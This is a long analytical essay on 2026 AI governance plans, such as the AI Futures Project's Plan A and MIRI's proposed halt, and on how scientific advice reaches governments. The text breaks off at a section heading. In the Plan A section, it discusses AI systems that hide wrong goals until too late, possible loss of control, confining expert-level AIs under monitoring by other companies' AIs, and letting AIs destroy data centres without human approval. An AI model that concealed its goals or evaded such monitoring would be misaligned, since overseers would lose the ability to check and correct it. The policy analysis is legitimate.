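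People who expect much faster progress can support resilience too. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a resilience plan across the American government. It also proposes a stronger role for CAISI, the federal body that works on frontier AI safety, and a national framework based on state safety laws. OpenAI takes recursive self-improvement seriously enough to want a law about reporting it, so its support for resilience can't depend on slow progress.

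Biological weapons are the hardest case for this approach. MIRI's team doubts that defences will keep up, because some technologies are much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against. Screening the customers of companies that sell biological materials would partly address this. It would stop some attackers regardless of what AI can do, but would do little about those who already had the materials.

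The two sides agree more about the near future than their reputations suggest. According to Asterisk, neither would be very surprised if AI still failed at some simple human tasks at the end of 2029, and both accept that benchmark scores overstate practical usefulness. They disagree about by how much. The rapid improvement in coding during 2026 makes the prediction about jobs harder to defend, but it doesn't refute the prediction that society will change slowly.

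### Plan A

The most detailed plan of 2026 is Plan A, a scenario announced in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, one of its six writers, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many years, maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

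The writers expect AI to automate AI research within a few years. An "intelligence explosion" could follow, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can check them. In the scenario, an American president faces that prospect around 2028 or 2029. Kokotajlo, interviewed in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes five options:

- Plan D: do nothing and let the companies race.
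- Plan C: add safeguards, but only as many as the country can afford without losing its lead over China, which means a delay of a few months.
- Plan B: do the same, and also sabotage Chinese AI to gain more time.
- Plan S: shut everything down.
- Plan A: make a deal with China under which both countries slow down.

In the group's short scenarios for B, C and D, negotiations fail because the United States won't let China verify that Americans are complying. So Plan A is mostly about verification. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how it would work.

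Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could control the supply of new chips by placing inspectors there. Most existing chips are in enormous data centres, and governments could use sales records to find many of the others. The group estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of the total. The governments would move these chips to licensed sites that both sides could inspect. The sites would have monitoring equipment that would take a year or two to develop. According to 80,000 Hours, this equipment would cost less than $10 billion at first and then add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

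Companies would keep developing AI under a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise together. The companies would also have to publish their research so that outsiders could find unsafe practices or hidden biases. In the mid-2030s, development would pause once AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts. Engineers would confine these systems to guarded data centres, have AI from other companies monitor them, and set them to work on alignment. The pause could last until alignment was solved.

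Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable but will take much longer than a few months. A very capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it is too late to act, so developers can't rely on testing a system and fixing whatever goes wrong. They may also have to abandon some designs and start again. He doubts that human researchers alone could solve it in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years.

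The writers give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He accepts that risk because he thinks AI would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. A reader who puts the present danger at 5% would probably also think Plan A safer than Kokotajlo does, so that 5% isn't directly comparable with his 15%.

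Plan A stems from the same fear of losing control as MIRI's proposal, but it rejects a halt of many decades. Alexander gives several reasons, most importantly that agreements collapse. The START and New START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades before the two countries fell out over Ukraine, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Hidden chips are another concern. By Plan A's calculations, a country secretly using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and eventually a computer of the size a university owns might be enough to train a dangerous system. MIRI lists how to monitor chips during a halt, and how to find means of control other than chips, among its open research questions.

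### What happens if the deal collapses

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, accepts that the world will have to slow down at some point but worries about what builds up in the meantime. Plan A restrains software while the stock of chips keeps growing. By his reading, the world would have about 100 times as much computing power in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much in 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so

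speed-up = 5^(number of tenfold increases)

If the deal collapsed in 2033, after two tenfold increases, the explosion would be 5² = 25 times as fast as in 2030. If it collapsed in 2040, after four increases, the explosion would be 5⁴ = 625 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Companies would also have published algorithms that the deal forbade anyone to use, and anyone who broke the deal could switch to them almost immediately.

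To guard against this, Plan A would let each country disable the other's computers if the other cheated. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from China. Chinese data centres would be in Canada, on the same terms.

Davidson doubts that detection and destruction would be fast enough, and he is even less sure that the injured country would carry out the destruction. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation, but here that fear would protect the country that cheated by discouraging the other from attacking. If China destroyed America's data centres, it would expect to lose its own, along with the factories and robots that could rebuild them, which by then would be most of the physical economy. A Chinese leader might well prefer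 to race. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without human approval, but governments would have to trust those systems with the decision to attack.

He leans towards freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this approach went badly, whereas nobody would want to destroy trillions of dollars' worth of chips if Plan A went badly. However, software is easier to steal than hardware, and developers short of chips may turn to designs whose reasoning people can't read, which makes safety harder to check.

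How much the objection matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. As Davidson says, if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up can't add much risk. If a chip shortage would have prevented the explosion and the risk was only 10%, Plan A could make things much worse. He remains sympathetic to the plan overall.

### Where the plans disagree, and what they share

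Most of the disagreements come from a small number of premises.

| Disagreement | Premise that accounts for it |
|---|---|
| Emergency measures, or ordinary institutions and resilience? | Whether AI will transform society within years or over decades |
| Halt for as long as necessary, or aim for about 2040? | How long an agreement can last, and whether expert-level AI can safely help to solve alignment |
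| A treaty, or threats of sabotage? | Whether rival governments can agree to inspections |
| Keep AI research secret, or publish it? | Whether theft by rivals and terrorists is more dangerous than hidden work and concentrated power |
| Keep adding chips, or freeze them? | Whether a deal would hold, and how fast AI would improve if it didn't |

The plans also disagree about secrecy, which is easy to miss. MIRI's team wants to keep algorithms secret because every extra group that can build frontier AI makes a halt harder to enforce. Plan A recommends that companies publish almost everything about their research, partly out of concern that a few chief executives could control armies of AI systems whose values nobody else had examined. A government that supported both plans in general terms would have to choose between them when it wrote security rules.

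Some early steps appear in several plans, and an official who hasn't chosen a plan can start with those.

| Step | Plans that use it |
|---|---|
| Find out where AI chips are and what they are doing | Off Switch; Plan A; deterrence, which needs at least a view of rivals' large projects |
| Build expertise on frontier AI inside government | Off Switch; Plan A; OpenAI's blueprint |
| Prepare for attacks and accidents | Off Switch; resilience; OpenAI's blueprint |

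A register of chips is a better candidate for early action than any of the plans taken whole. It would cost little compared with a moratorium, and if AI advances faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, it would save time that couldn't be made up later. If they are right, the register wouldn't be worth much to a government that followed their advice.

### Testing plans with scenarios and role-play

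The AI Futures Project believes that many proposals look sound only while they stay abstract. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends trying to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better, and noticing where the story stops being believable. This can expose a missing detail, such as who would move the chips. But the writer chooses what every character does. Alexander acknowledges that in Plan A, America makes only good decisions, while other countries act in their own interests. A reader commenting on the announcement of *AI 2040* asked why the story left out a government takeover of the AI companies, which might be popular with voters.

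Scenarios written by someone else are a harder test of a plan because the planner can't adjust them. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science, combines six major uncertainties into five possible futures. The scenarios deliberately leave out any British policy response so that officials can add their own and see how well it would work in each.

Role-play also has people other than the planner decide how the other characters act. RAND and the team behind the game Intelligence Rising both run exercises in which people play decision-makers in an imagined AI crisis or race. An exercise on Plan A could give one group evidence that the United States had probably cheated and ask it, as the Chinese leadership, whether to destroy the data centres. If the players argued until time ran out, the planners would learn that the leadership might fail to decide in time, which their own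 scenario might never have shown.

The outcome of a role-play exercise is weak evidence about what a real government would do. Players don't lose their jobs or damage their country's economy if they choose badly. The organisers decide how fast AI improves and what each side knows, and those choices can largely determine whether the game ends in a race or an agreement. People who volunteer to spend a day on an AI crisis are also likely to take AI risk more seriously than the average minister. Even if nine games out of ten ended in a treaty, that wouldn't mean a real treaty was 90% likely. Role-play is better for finding moves that planners overlooked, as Lempert's RAND colleagues did when they invented surprises for his environmental strategy.

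### Nuclear control in 1945 and 1946

When asked why anyone should write a plan for such an uncertain future, Kokotajlo quoted the saying "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". Dafoe had earlier used the same saying, which he credits to Eisenhower, to support his prediction that blueprints written years ahead will almost certainly fail.

Dafoe's example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. In 1913 H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and some of their political consequences, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see, before the weapons existed, that the world would need to control them. But when governments tried in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on things no novelist could have known. Dafoe mentions bargaining over Eastern Europe, espionage, the technical details of making a bomb, the rules of the new United Nations, and the personalities of Truman,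 Stalin and their advisers.

The example fits only part of his claim. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the most serious plan, dates from 1946, after the bombing of Hiroshima. It was written with knowledge of how the weapons worked and which governments had to be persuaded, and it still failed. This suggests that a well-informed plan written at the right moment can fail too, which is, if anything, more discouraging than evidence that plans fail because people write them too early. Wells is better evidence that thinking ahead helps, though he provided a warning rather than a plan.

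It is also unclear how much the individuals mattered. Dafoe blames Baruch for distorting the report and presenting it badly. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators, while the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first. A better negotiator might have narrowed these differences. But Stalin was already building a bomb, which the Soviet Union tested in 1949, and he might have refused any plan that let inspectors in.

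Plan A is meant to avoid a dispute over who disarms first by having both countries submit to inspection and raise the capability ceiling at the same time. Kokotajlo also thinks the incentives differ from those of 1946, when an American president had little reason to fear losing control of his own bombs, whereas a government that builds superintelligence might lose control of it. He expects cooperation to resemble the wartime alliance between Washington and Moscow more than a treaty signing, with hundreds of officials in constant contact. That alliance didn't depend on complete trust, since the Soviet Union was spying on the Manhattan Project.

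Plan A has already changed. When it came out in early July 2026, it centred on a deal between the United States and China. Later that month, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argued that Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones.

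## How does advice reach the people who decide?

Kokotajlo's revised plan requires the American government to act first. Publishing the plan is only part of making that happen, because someone in that government would have to hear about it, trust the people who wrote it, and remember it when a decision came up.

### Written answers and trusted people

Dafoe explains the influence of research with a two-stage "asset-decision model". Research produces assets, and somebody later draws on them to make an important decision. The assets he lists include the technical solutions and strategic insights that most people expect from research, but also a shared perception of the risks, a more cooperative worldview, and competent advisers with the credibility and connections to be heard.

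Under what Dafoe calls the product model, research is valuable mainly because it produces written answers to specific questions. The model suits well-defined problems, as when a government funds vaccine research because it wants a vaccine. METR's study of Anthropic also fits the model. Dafoe thinks researchers help keep it popular because funders like a concrete story and careers depend on publications.

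Dafoe prefers a field-building model. A researcher who spends a year studying how to verify a treaty on AI will write a paper, but also learn a lot that doesn't fit in it, meet specialists in other fields, perhaps train a junior colleague, and become someone a ministry might call. Dafoe says he finds it hard to write down most of what he has learned from his own work on international control, but could apply it to whatever situation arises. He estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside the written product.

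That figure is Dafoe's judgement, and he doesn't describe any measurement behind it. He also directed a research centre that trained people of this kind, which gave him a reason to favour a high number. To test the figure, someone would have to compare decisions in which officials had only a good report with similar decisions in which they also had a good adviser, and there are few such cases in AI policy so far.

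Even if the figure is right, it doesn't follow that researchers should write less, because an adviser whose papers are poor won't have much credibility to lend to others. Dafoe thinks aiming for good papers may still be the best way to get everything else. Governments treat basic science similarly, awarding grants on the merits of the research but justifying the budget by the skilled people and new businesses that result.

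### What officials do with research

The usual way of classifying the uses of research goes back to the American sociologist Carol Weiss. Her article *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) listed seven uses, which later writers often reduce to three.

Instrumental use means that a finding directly settles a particular decision. It is rarer than researchers tend to hope, because the decision-maker must have a question that evidence can answer and be willing to act on the answer. An if-then commitment is an attempt to arrange instrumental use in advance. Anthropic's threshold replaced a vague worry with a number that METR could estimate, but the estimate was too close to the threshold to settle the decision.

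Conceptual use means that research slowly changes how decision-makers see a problem. The idea of marginal risk is an example. Experts disagree about how much marginal risk openly released models pose, but many now accept that this is the right question. A legislator who has absorbed the idea will ask about marginal risk whenever a bill comes up, and may not remember where the idea came from.

In political use, someone who has already decided looks for research that supports the decision. Ministers on both sides of a proposed law can quote the *International AI Safety Report*, opponents for how uncertain it says the evidence is and supporters for its warning about waiting too long. Political use usually comes with a citation, while conceptual use often leaves no trace, so measuring influence by counting citations in speeches will probably overestimate political use and miss most conceptual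 use.

The timing of advice matters too. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why an idea can go nowhere for years and then become law within months. He argued that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Officials start to see something as a problem, often after a disaster. Specialists work on proposals whether or not anyone has asked for them. Elections and changes in public mood alter what politicians are willing to do. A policy window is the short period when the three coincide, and by then it is usually too late to start designing a proposal.

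The proposal that is ready may also be the wrong one. *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives opioids as an example. Voters in the 2010s wanted federal action, and Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018. The laws dealt mainly with prescriptions, but illegally produced fentanyl was driving the rise in deaths, which continued through 2022. Advisers on AI could easily make the same mistake, for example by preparing a bill that covers only models trained with a lot of computing power.

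### Reports, briefings and testimony

Publishing a report is the cheapest way to advise a government, and think tanks, universities and AI companies all do it, but it is hard to get anyone to read the report. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) notes that the NeurIPS conference received over 25,000 submissions that year, while basic facts such as what people use AI models for remained unclear. He doubts that plain-language summaries of papers help officials much, since a language model can produce one on demand. A good policy brief relates the evidence to the decision the official has to make.

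In a private briefing, the official can admit to not understanding something, and the adviser can find out which options are politically possible. But nobody else can check the advice. An adviser who overstates a finding in a published report may face a public correction, but in a private meeting there may be nobody who knows enough to object.

Testimony is public, so critics can respond to it. In July 2023, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei testified at the same US Senate hearing. Testimony can also reach people outside the committee. Megan Garcia, whose teenage son died after long conversations with a chatbot, testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists her testimony among its sources.

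Legislators choose the witnesses and the questions at a hearing, and a witness may have only a few minutes to speak. Witnesses can also argue for delay, as a cancer doctor did when testifying on smoking in 1965. Organisations that aren't invited to testify can still send a public comment when an agency asks for views.

### Experts who work inside government

A fellowship pays for an expert to work in a government office for a limited period, usually with training and mentoring. TechCongress, for instance, places technologists with members and committees of the US Congress. In a secondment, an employer lends an employee to the government, often while still paying part of their salary. American universities and some nonprofits can lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

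The case for both arrangements is that politicians don't have time to become experts on every issue, so they rely on people they trust. 80,000 Hours argues that even fairly junior staff can therefore make a big difference, and that carrying out a policy well is often harder than thinking of one. Carrying it out requires drafting language that will hold up and persuading other agencies to cooperate. Congressional committee staff tend to do more of this work than members' personal staff.

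Insiders can also respond quickly. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) reports that a US Department of Commerce directive forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide in June 2026, and that the suspension lasted 18 days. An official who already understood the models could have advised on that decision the same afternoon, but no outside group could have researched, reviewed and published a report in time to affect it.

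This route's weaknesses also come from its closeness to power. Most jobs in Congress are partisan, and political appointees in agencies usually leave when the presidency changes hands, so an expert with ties to one party may have no influence for years. Security clearances can take many months. Turnover is high, so a fellow may build trust with a superior who then leaves. A secondee may hesitate to recommend something that would hurt the employer they will return to.

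Mistakes in government are also more serious, because a bad policy is much harder to reverse than a bad think tank report is to correct. 80,000 Hours warns that an expert might associate AI safety with one political camp, making it easier for the other to dismiss, or might give the impression that someone is managing the risks when nobody is.

This route fits Dafoe's view that experts need trusted access to the people making decisions. But the career guide offers only reasons and advice. It doesn't report how many fellows stay in government or which decisions they changed, so it can't confirm his 80% figure.

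### Government institutes that test models

A government can also employ its own testers, so that ministers don't have to depend entirely on a company's description of its own product. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the American equivalent is now called CAISI. Their staff test models by trying to make them help with a cyberattack or some other dangerous task. In 2024, the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

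They still depend on the company for access, which was voluntary in these cases. A government can also redirect its own institute. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which calls the institutions needed for independent assessment "embryonic". These countries have the most to gain from a shared scientific assessment.

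### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 wanted a common evidence base on general-purpose AI. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the work, according to its notice on the *International AI Safety Report*. His team published an interim version in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, and the full report in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The 2026 edition came out in time for the summit in India.

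More than 30 people wrote that edition, and they had full discretion over the text. Governments and international organisations nominate the members of the advisory panel, who could give only technical feedback. Nominees have included academics and officials. Brazil chose a professor at the University of São Paulo, and Canada chose its chief science adviser. According to a British notice about the panel for the *International AI Safety Report*, members' tasks also include promoting the findings in their own countries. Governments are more likely to consider a report if a well-connected person in each capital promotes it than if it only arrives by email.

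The writers first sent early drafts to outside specialists. The advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society then reviewed a combined draft. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which could therefore comment on an assessment of their own products, but the writers decided which comments to accept.

The writers also decide which research to trust. They don't require sources to be peer reviewed, which lets them use recent work. According to Bommasani, who has worked on both editions, they judge a source by its originality, its impact and how openly it describes its methods and limitations. The choice of writers therefore matters more, because a different team might select different studies.

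The 2026 team held fairly diverse views on AI. The writing group included Tom Davidson, who worries about an intelligence explosion, and Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to change society over decades. Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Kapoor, was a senior adviser. Bengio and colleagues state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor or of its chair.

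The same writers control the executive summary, so governments don't negotiate its wording. In October 2025, the team also began publishing shorter updates between editions. These help because a full edition takes a long time to prepare. Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, a year before it came out.

Because the report makes no policy recommendations, governments with opposite policies can accept it without embarrassment. But it also gives them no proposal to use when a policy window opens. A government that has read about biological weapons in the report still has to find someone to draft a law. The politicians who wrote the forewords partly filled this gap, but each emphasised what suited their own country.

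The report is less international than its title suggests. The British AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec, so the British government supplies much of the staff. The nominating countries listed in the 2026 edition don't include the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, although many of the writers work at American universities.

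### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader membership and a more political origin. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for 40 experts to serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines.

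More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 places, according to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Three UN bodies reviewed them, the Secretary-General recommended a list, and the General Assembly appointed everyone on it. The Assembly had created the panel without a vote in August 2025, but two countries, the United States and Paraguay, voted against the appointments in February 2026, while 117 voted in favour, according to the United Nations. An American diplomat quoted by Newsday called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

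Two Americans nevertheless sit on the panel, so it has American expertise, but it lacks the support of the government that probably has the most power over frontier developers. If Dafoe is right about the value of trusted access, this is a serious weakness that better writing won't fix.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and had three months to produce a report. Its members held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The panel's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual UN meeting it was meant to inform. Delegates who wanted more than the executive summary had five days to read 58 pages. The UN issued the summary in its six official languages but offers the full report only in English and French.

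As with the *International AI Safety Report*, the members had full discretion over the content. They describe the text as a "broad consensus" and don't expect each member to endorse every point. The Assembly had excluded military uses of AI from their mandate, so the text doesn't cover them. A government worried about autonomous weapons, or about a military race to build superintelligence, needs advice from somewhere else.

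The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is barred from prescribing policy, but this rule is harder to apply than it sounds. The panel concludes that governments, scientists and frontier developers need a more sustained way to talk to each other, and it calls a UN platform "one promising option". That is close to a recommendation, and it favours the UN, which created the panel. A reader could accept the evidence that existing forums are patchy and still think another host would be better.

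In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke explains why so much about the panel remains unsettled. He represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The bloc wanted a way for governments to guide the panel, but richer countries strongly opposed this. Governments couldn't agree, so they passed a vague resolution that left the experts to write their own rules of procedure. Oweke says governments also didn't want to give the secretariat to the UN's digital office, which now coordinates it.

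Tucker and colleagues think the panel hasn't yet shown that it is independent of governments or industry. They want it to publish how it chooses topics, weighs evidence and handles disagreement, along with its members' financial interests. Candidates had to declare their interests when they applied, but the declarations aren't public. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues say none of this is evidence of improper influence.

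Their strongest criticism is that the report merges differing views into a single broad consensus, although the job of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI includes recording where experts disagree. But the report does explain why forecasts diverge on whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, which is that they rest on different assumptions about adoption and the creation of new tasks. Its notes cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects a productivity gain of no more than 0.71% over ten years, and a scenario by Korinek and Suh in which full automation makes output rise sharply while wages collapse. The criticism is more persuasive when applied to disagreement among the panel's own members, because readers can't tell which points, if any, individual members reject.

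The two assessments overlap too much for a government to treat them as confirming each other. Like Bengio, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were involved in both. They sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, which the UN panel cites as a source.

### How the climate panel does it

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the UN established in 1988, gives governments a much larger role. They help set the scope of each report and nominate experts, though a bureau of experts makes the final selection. The authors seek agreement through repeated discussion, without voting. Where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms that correspond to numerical probabilities.

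Governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line and can propose changes, but the scientists can veto any that misrepresent the science. This is slow, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dispute it later. Bommasani explains that countries aren't supposed to reopen the approved findings during UN climate negotiations. Neither of the AI assessments has a comparable approval process, so a government can disregard findings it dislikes.

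| | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | A bureau of experts, from nominations | A chair commissioned by Britain leads the writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends them; the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who settles the summary | Governments and scientists together | The writers | The panel's members |
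| Recommends policies | No | No | Not supposed to |
| Time for a full report | Six to seven years | About a year | Three months for the first, then annual |

The most obvious reason not to copy the climate panel is that it is too slow. Even if the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled only every seven months, it would double about ten times during a six-year assessment, a thousandfold increase. Governments could approve a short annual summary without the rest of the process, but Oweke reports that approval has become harder for the climate panel as climate change has become more politicised. AI is already becoming politicised too.

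Seeking agreement can also lead a report to leave out extreme possibilities. Critics of the climate panel argue that its reports concentrate on expected outcomes because everyone can accept those. In AI, experts disagree most about the extreme risks, so line-by-line approval might remove the passages about loss of control and keep those about chatbots' factual errors. A government could then read an accurate summary and learn little about the danger that most needs a decision in advance.

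The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a compromise in which an advisory council would review each annual report, add footnotes recording dissent, and change the wording if two-thirds of its members agreed. No single member could block a sentence, though a large enough group could still weaken one. The General Assembly gave no outside body that power, and the panel only has to hear governments' views, up to twice a year.

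### A conference as the voice of the field

In 2025, Bommasani knew of no established process through which AI scientists could reach and declare a consensus, although many researchers produce evidence about AI and the *International AI Safety Report* gathers it well. By consensus he means general agreement among experts, built up over time from rigorous evidence. He wants NeurIPS to provide such a process.

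He argues that a consensus has to be legitimate among scientists and credible to everyone else. NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in person in 2024, from many disciplines, and is among the most prestigious venues in science. He doubts that the AI summits could build such a consensus, because politics affects them too much. At the first summit, in 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". In Paris in 2025, her successor, JD Vance, said he hadn't come to talk about AI safety.

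Bommasani proposes starting with experiments that need few resources. A working group could meet throughout the year and present its conclusions at NeurIPS. The conference could also invite papers that survey scientists' views or try to reconcile conflicting results, and it could hold debates and poll attendees before and after. These polls would need careful interpretation, since attendees may change their minds because one speaker was more persuasive, even though the evidence has not changed.

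He would begin with technical questions that hold up policy. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires some developers to test their models with "state of the art" methods, but no agreed list of these methods exists. Scientists also disagree about whether laws should use computing power to decide which models to cover. Some consider it workable, some call it a poor proxy for risk, and others would use it only alongside more direct measures of danger.

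Many researchers would object that a scientific conference should not get involved in policy. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy and has often widened its scope. He would also keep the conference out of ideological questions, such as whether governments should regulate AI at all. Those questions may be hard to separate from technical ones. The choice of a threshold, for example, is partly technical, but it also determines which companies have to obey the law.

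Others think AI researchers are too divided to agree on anything useful, since some expect AI to replace all human labour within a few years and some regard it as an important but normal technology. Bommasani points out that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely and needed sustained effort to reach a consensus. He adds that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure what is happening now. The second point is his best answer, and it suggests that the conference should attempt much less than the climate panel does.

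Industry influence is a harder problem. AI companies help fund NeurIPS, employ many of its attendees and have staff among its leaders. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. But a reviewer with a conflict can pass the paper to someone else, whereas much of the field has some stake in which models a law covers. NeurIPS would probably need to publish company employees' votes separately from everyone else's.

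He wrote before the UN panel existed in its present form, and was unsure whether it would survive American opposition. It has survived so far, which weakens his claim that there is no alternative. However, the panel's 40 members must cover everything from farming to child safety, so they are unlikely to settle which cybersecurity test is valid. A legislature writing a capability test into an audit law needs to know that, and a few hundred specialists who already meet every December might be able to answer it.

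## Whose advice gets heard?

Even if specialists agreed on which cybersecurity test was valid, an agency would hear from many other people before it wrote the test into a rule. Companies, trade associations, campaigners and universities send advice, and some can afford to send much more than others. US federal agencies keep the best record of this advice. Before issuing most rules, they have to publish a proposal, accept written comments from anyone and consider them. They usually post the comments online.

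### Regulatory capture and information capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit. It is easier to allege than to prove. If Congress adopted OpenAI's proposed reporting duty, the law would match what one regulated company wanted, but legislators might have passed it because they thought it was a good idea. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter on this point. Someone who alleges capture also has to show what the rule would otherwise have been and how the company changed it.

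Information capture, a narrower idea from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, means gaining control of a decision through the volume and technical complexity of the information one supplies. Suppose an agency with four AI specialists asks how developers should test their models, and one developer sends 900 pages about its own methods. Even if every page were accurate, the specialists would spend weeks looking at the problem from that developer's point of view, and a small charity couldn't afford to check the material or write a reply. AI regulators seem especially exposed to this because developers control so much of the evidence.

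### What people send to US agencies about AI

Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in the sources that commenters cite. They searched the Federal Register, where US agencies announce rules and consultations, for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "frontier model". From 208 results, they kept 40 consultations that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. Ten agencies ran these consultations, some on a proposed rule and others only to gather information.

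These consultations drew 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, because earlier work suggests such comments rarely contain much substance. Individuals wrote about 80% of these short comments. The researchers also removed duplicates from mass campaigns, files without readable text, and supplementary attachments. That left 2,664 comments, mostly from people with the time or staff to write at length. The study therefore can't show how agencies treat, for example, the artists who sent nearly identical letters objecting to AI companies' use of their work. One of the paper's regressions groups all 2,664 comments into 26 consultations, so the evidence may come from fewer than 40 consultations.

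The researchers used language models for much of the sorting. One model extracted the citations, with accuracy scores between 0.81 and 0.86 out of 1 against about 100 comments the researchers had annotated by hand. Another assigned organisations to industry codes and was correct in 84 of 100 test cases. The researchers kept its more confident answers and classified some of the others themselves. Errors of this size could hide or create small differences between groups, but probably not the largest ones in the results.

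The comments cited 26,540 sources. About 54% were websites, 20% research articles, 19% government documents and 6% laws or court cases. "Website" is the least informative category because it covers anything from a news story to a technical report on a company's blog.

In the study's model, a business comment of typical length contained about four citations. The table compares other groups with businesses for comments of the same length. An asterisk marks a figure that isn't reliably different from the one for businesses.

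| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.13* | 2.29 | 3.33 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84* |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| University | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59* | 1.19* |

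Compared with businesses, universities mostly cite more research, while civil society organisations cite more of everything. The row for trade associations is the most surprising, because many of them represent the businesses in the first row. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms write informally and leave their associations to cite the law. Counting only the firms would therefore underestimate how well industry documents its case.

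About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The share ranged from 26% for trade associations to 51% for civil society organisations, but the differences between groups were no longer reliable after adjusting for comment length and the habits of individual organisations. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and others may follow. An agency that ignored preprints would miss much of the recent research on AI, but if it accepts them it has to judge their quality itself, which again favours commenters who can explain a paper to busy officials.

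Self-citation was common in all groups, although the researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work more than others do, as an earlier study of public health consultations had found. About 56% of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited themselves at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

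In Tran and colleagues' data, universities' own work made up 40% of the research that universities cited, compared with 16% for businesses. These figures don't support the statement in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, compared with 39% for universities.

### Why few citations don't rule out capture

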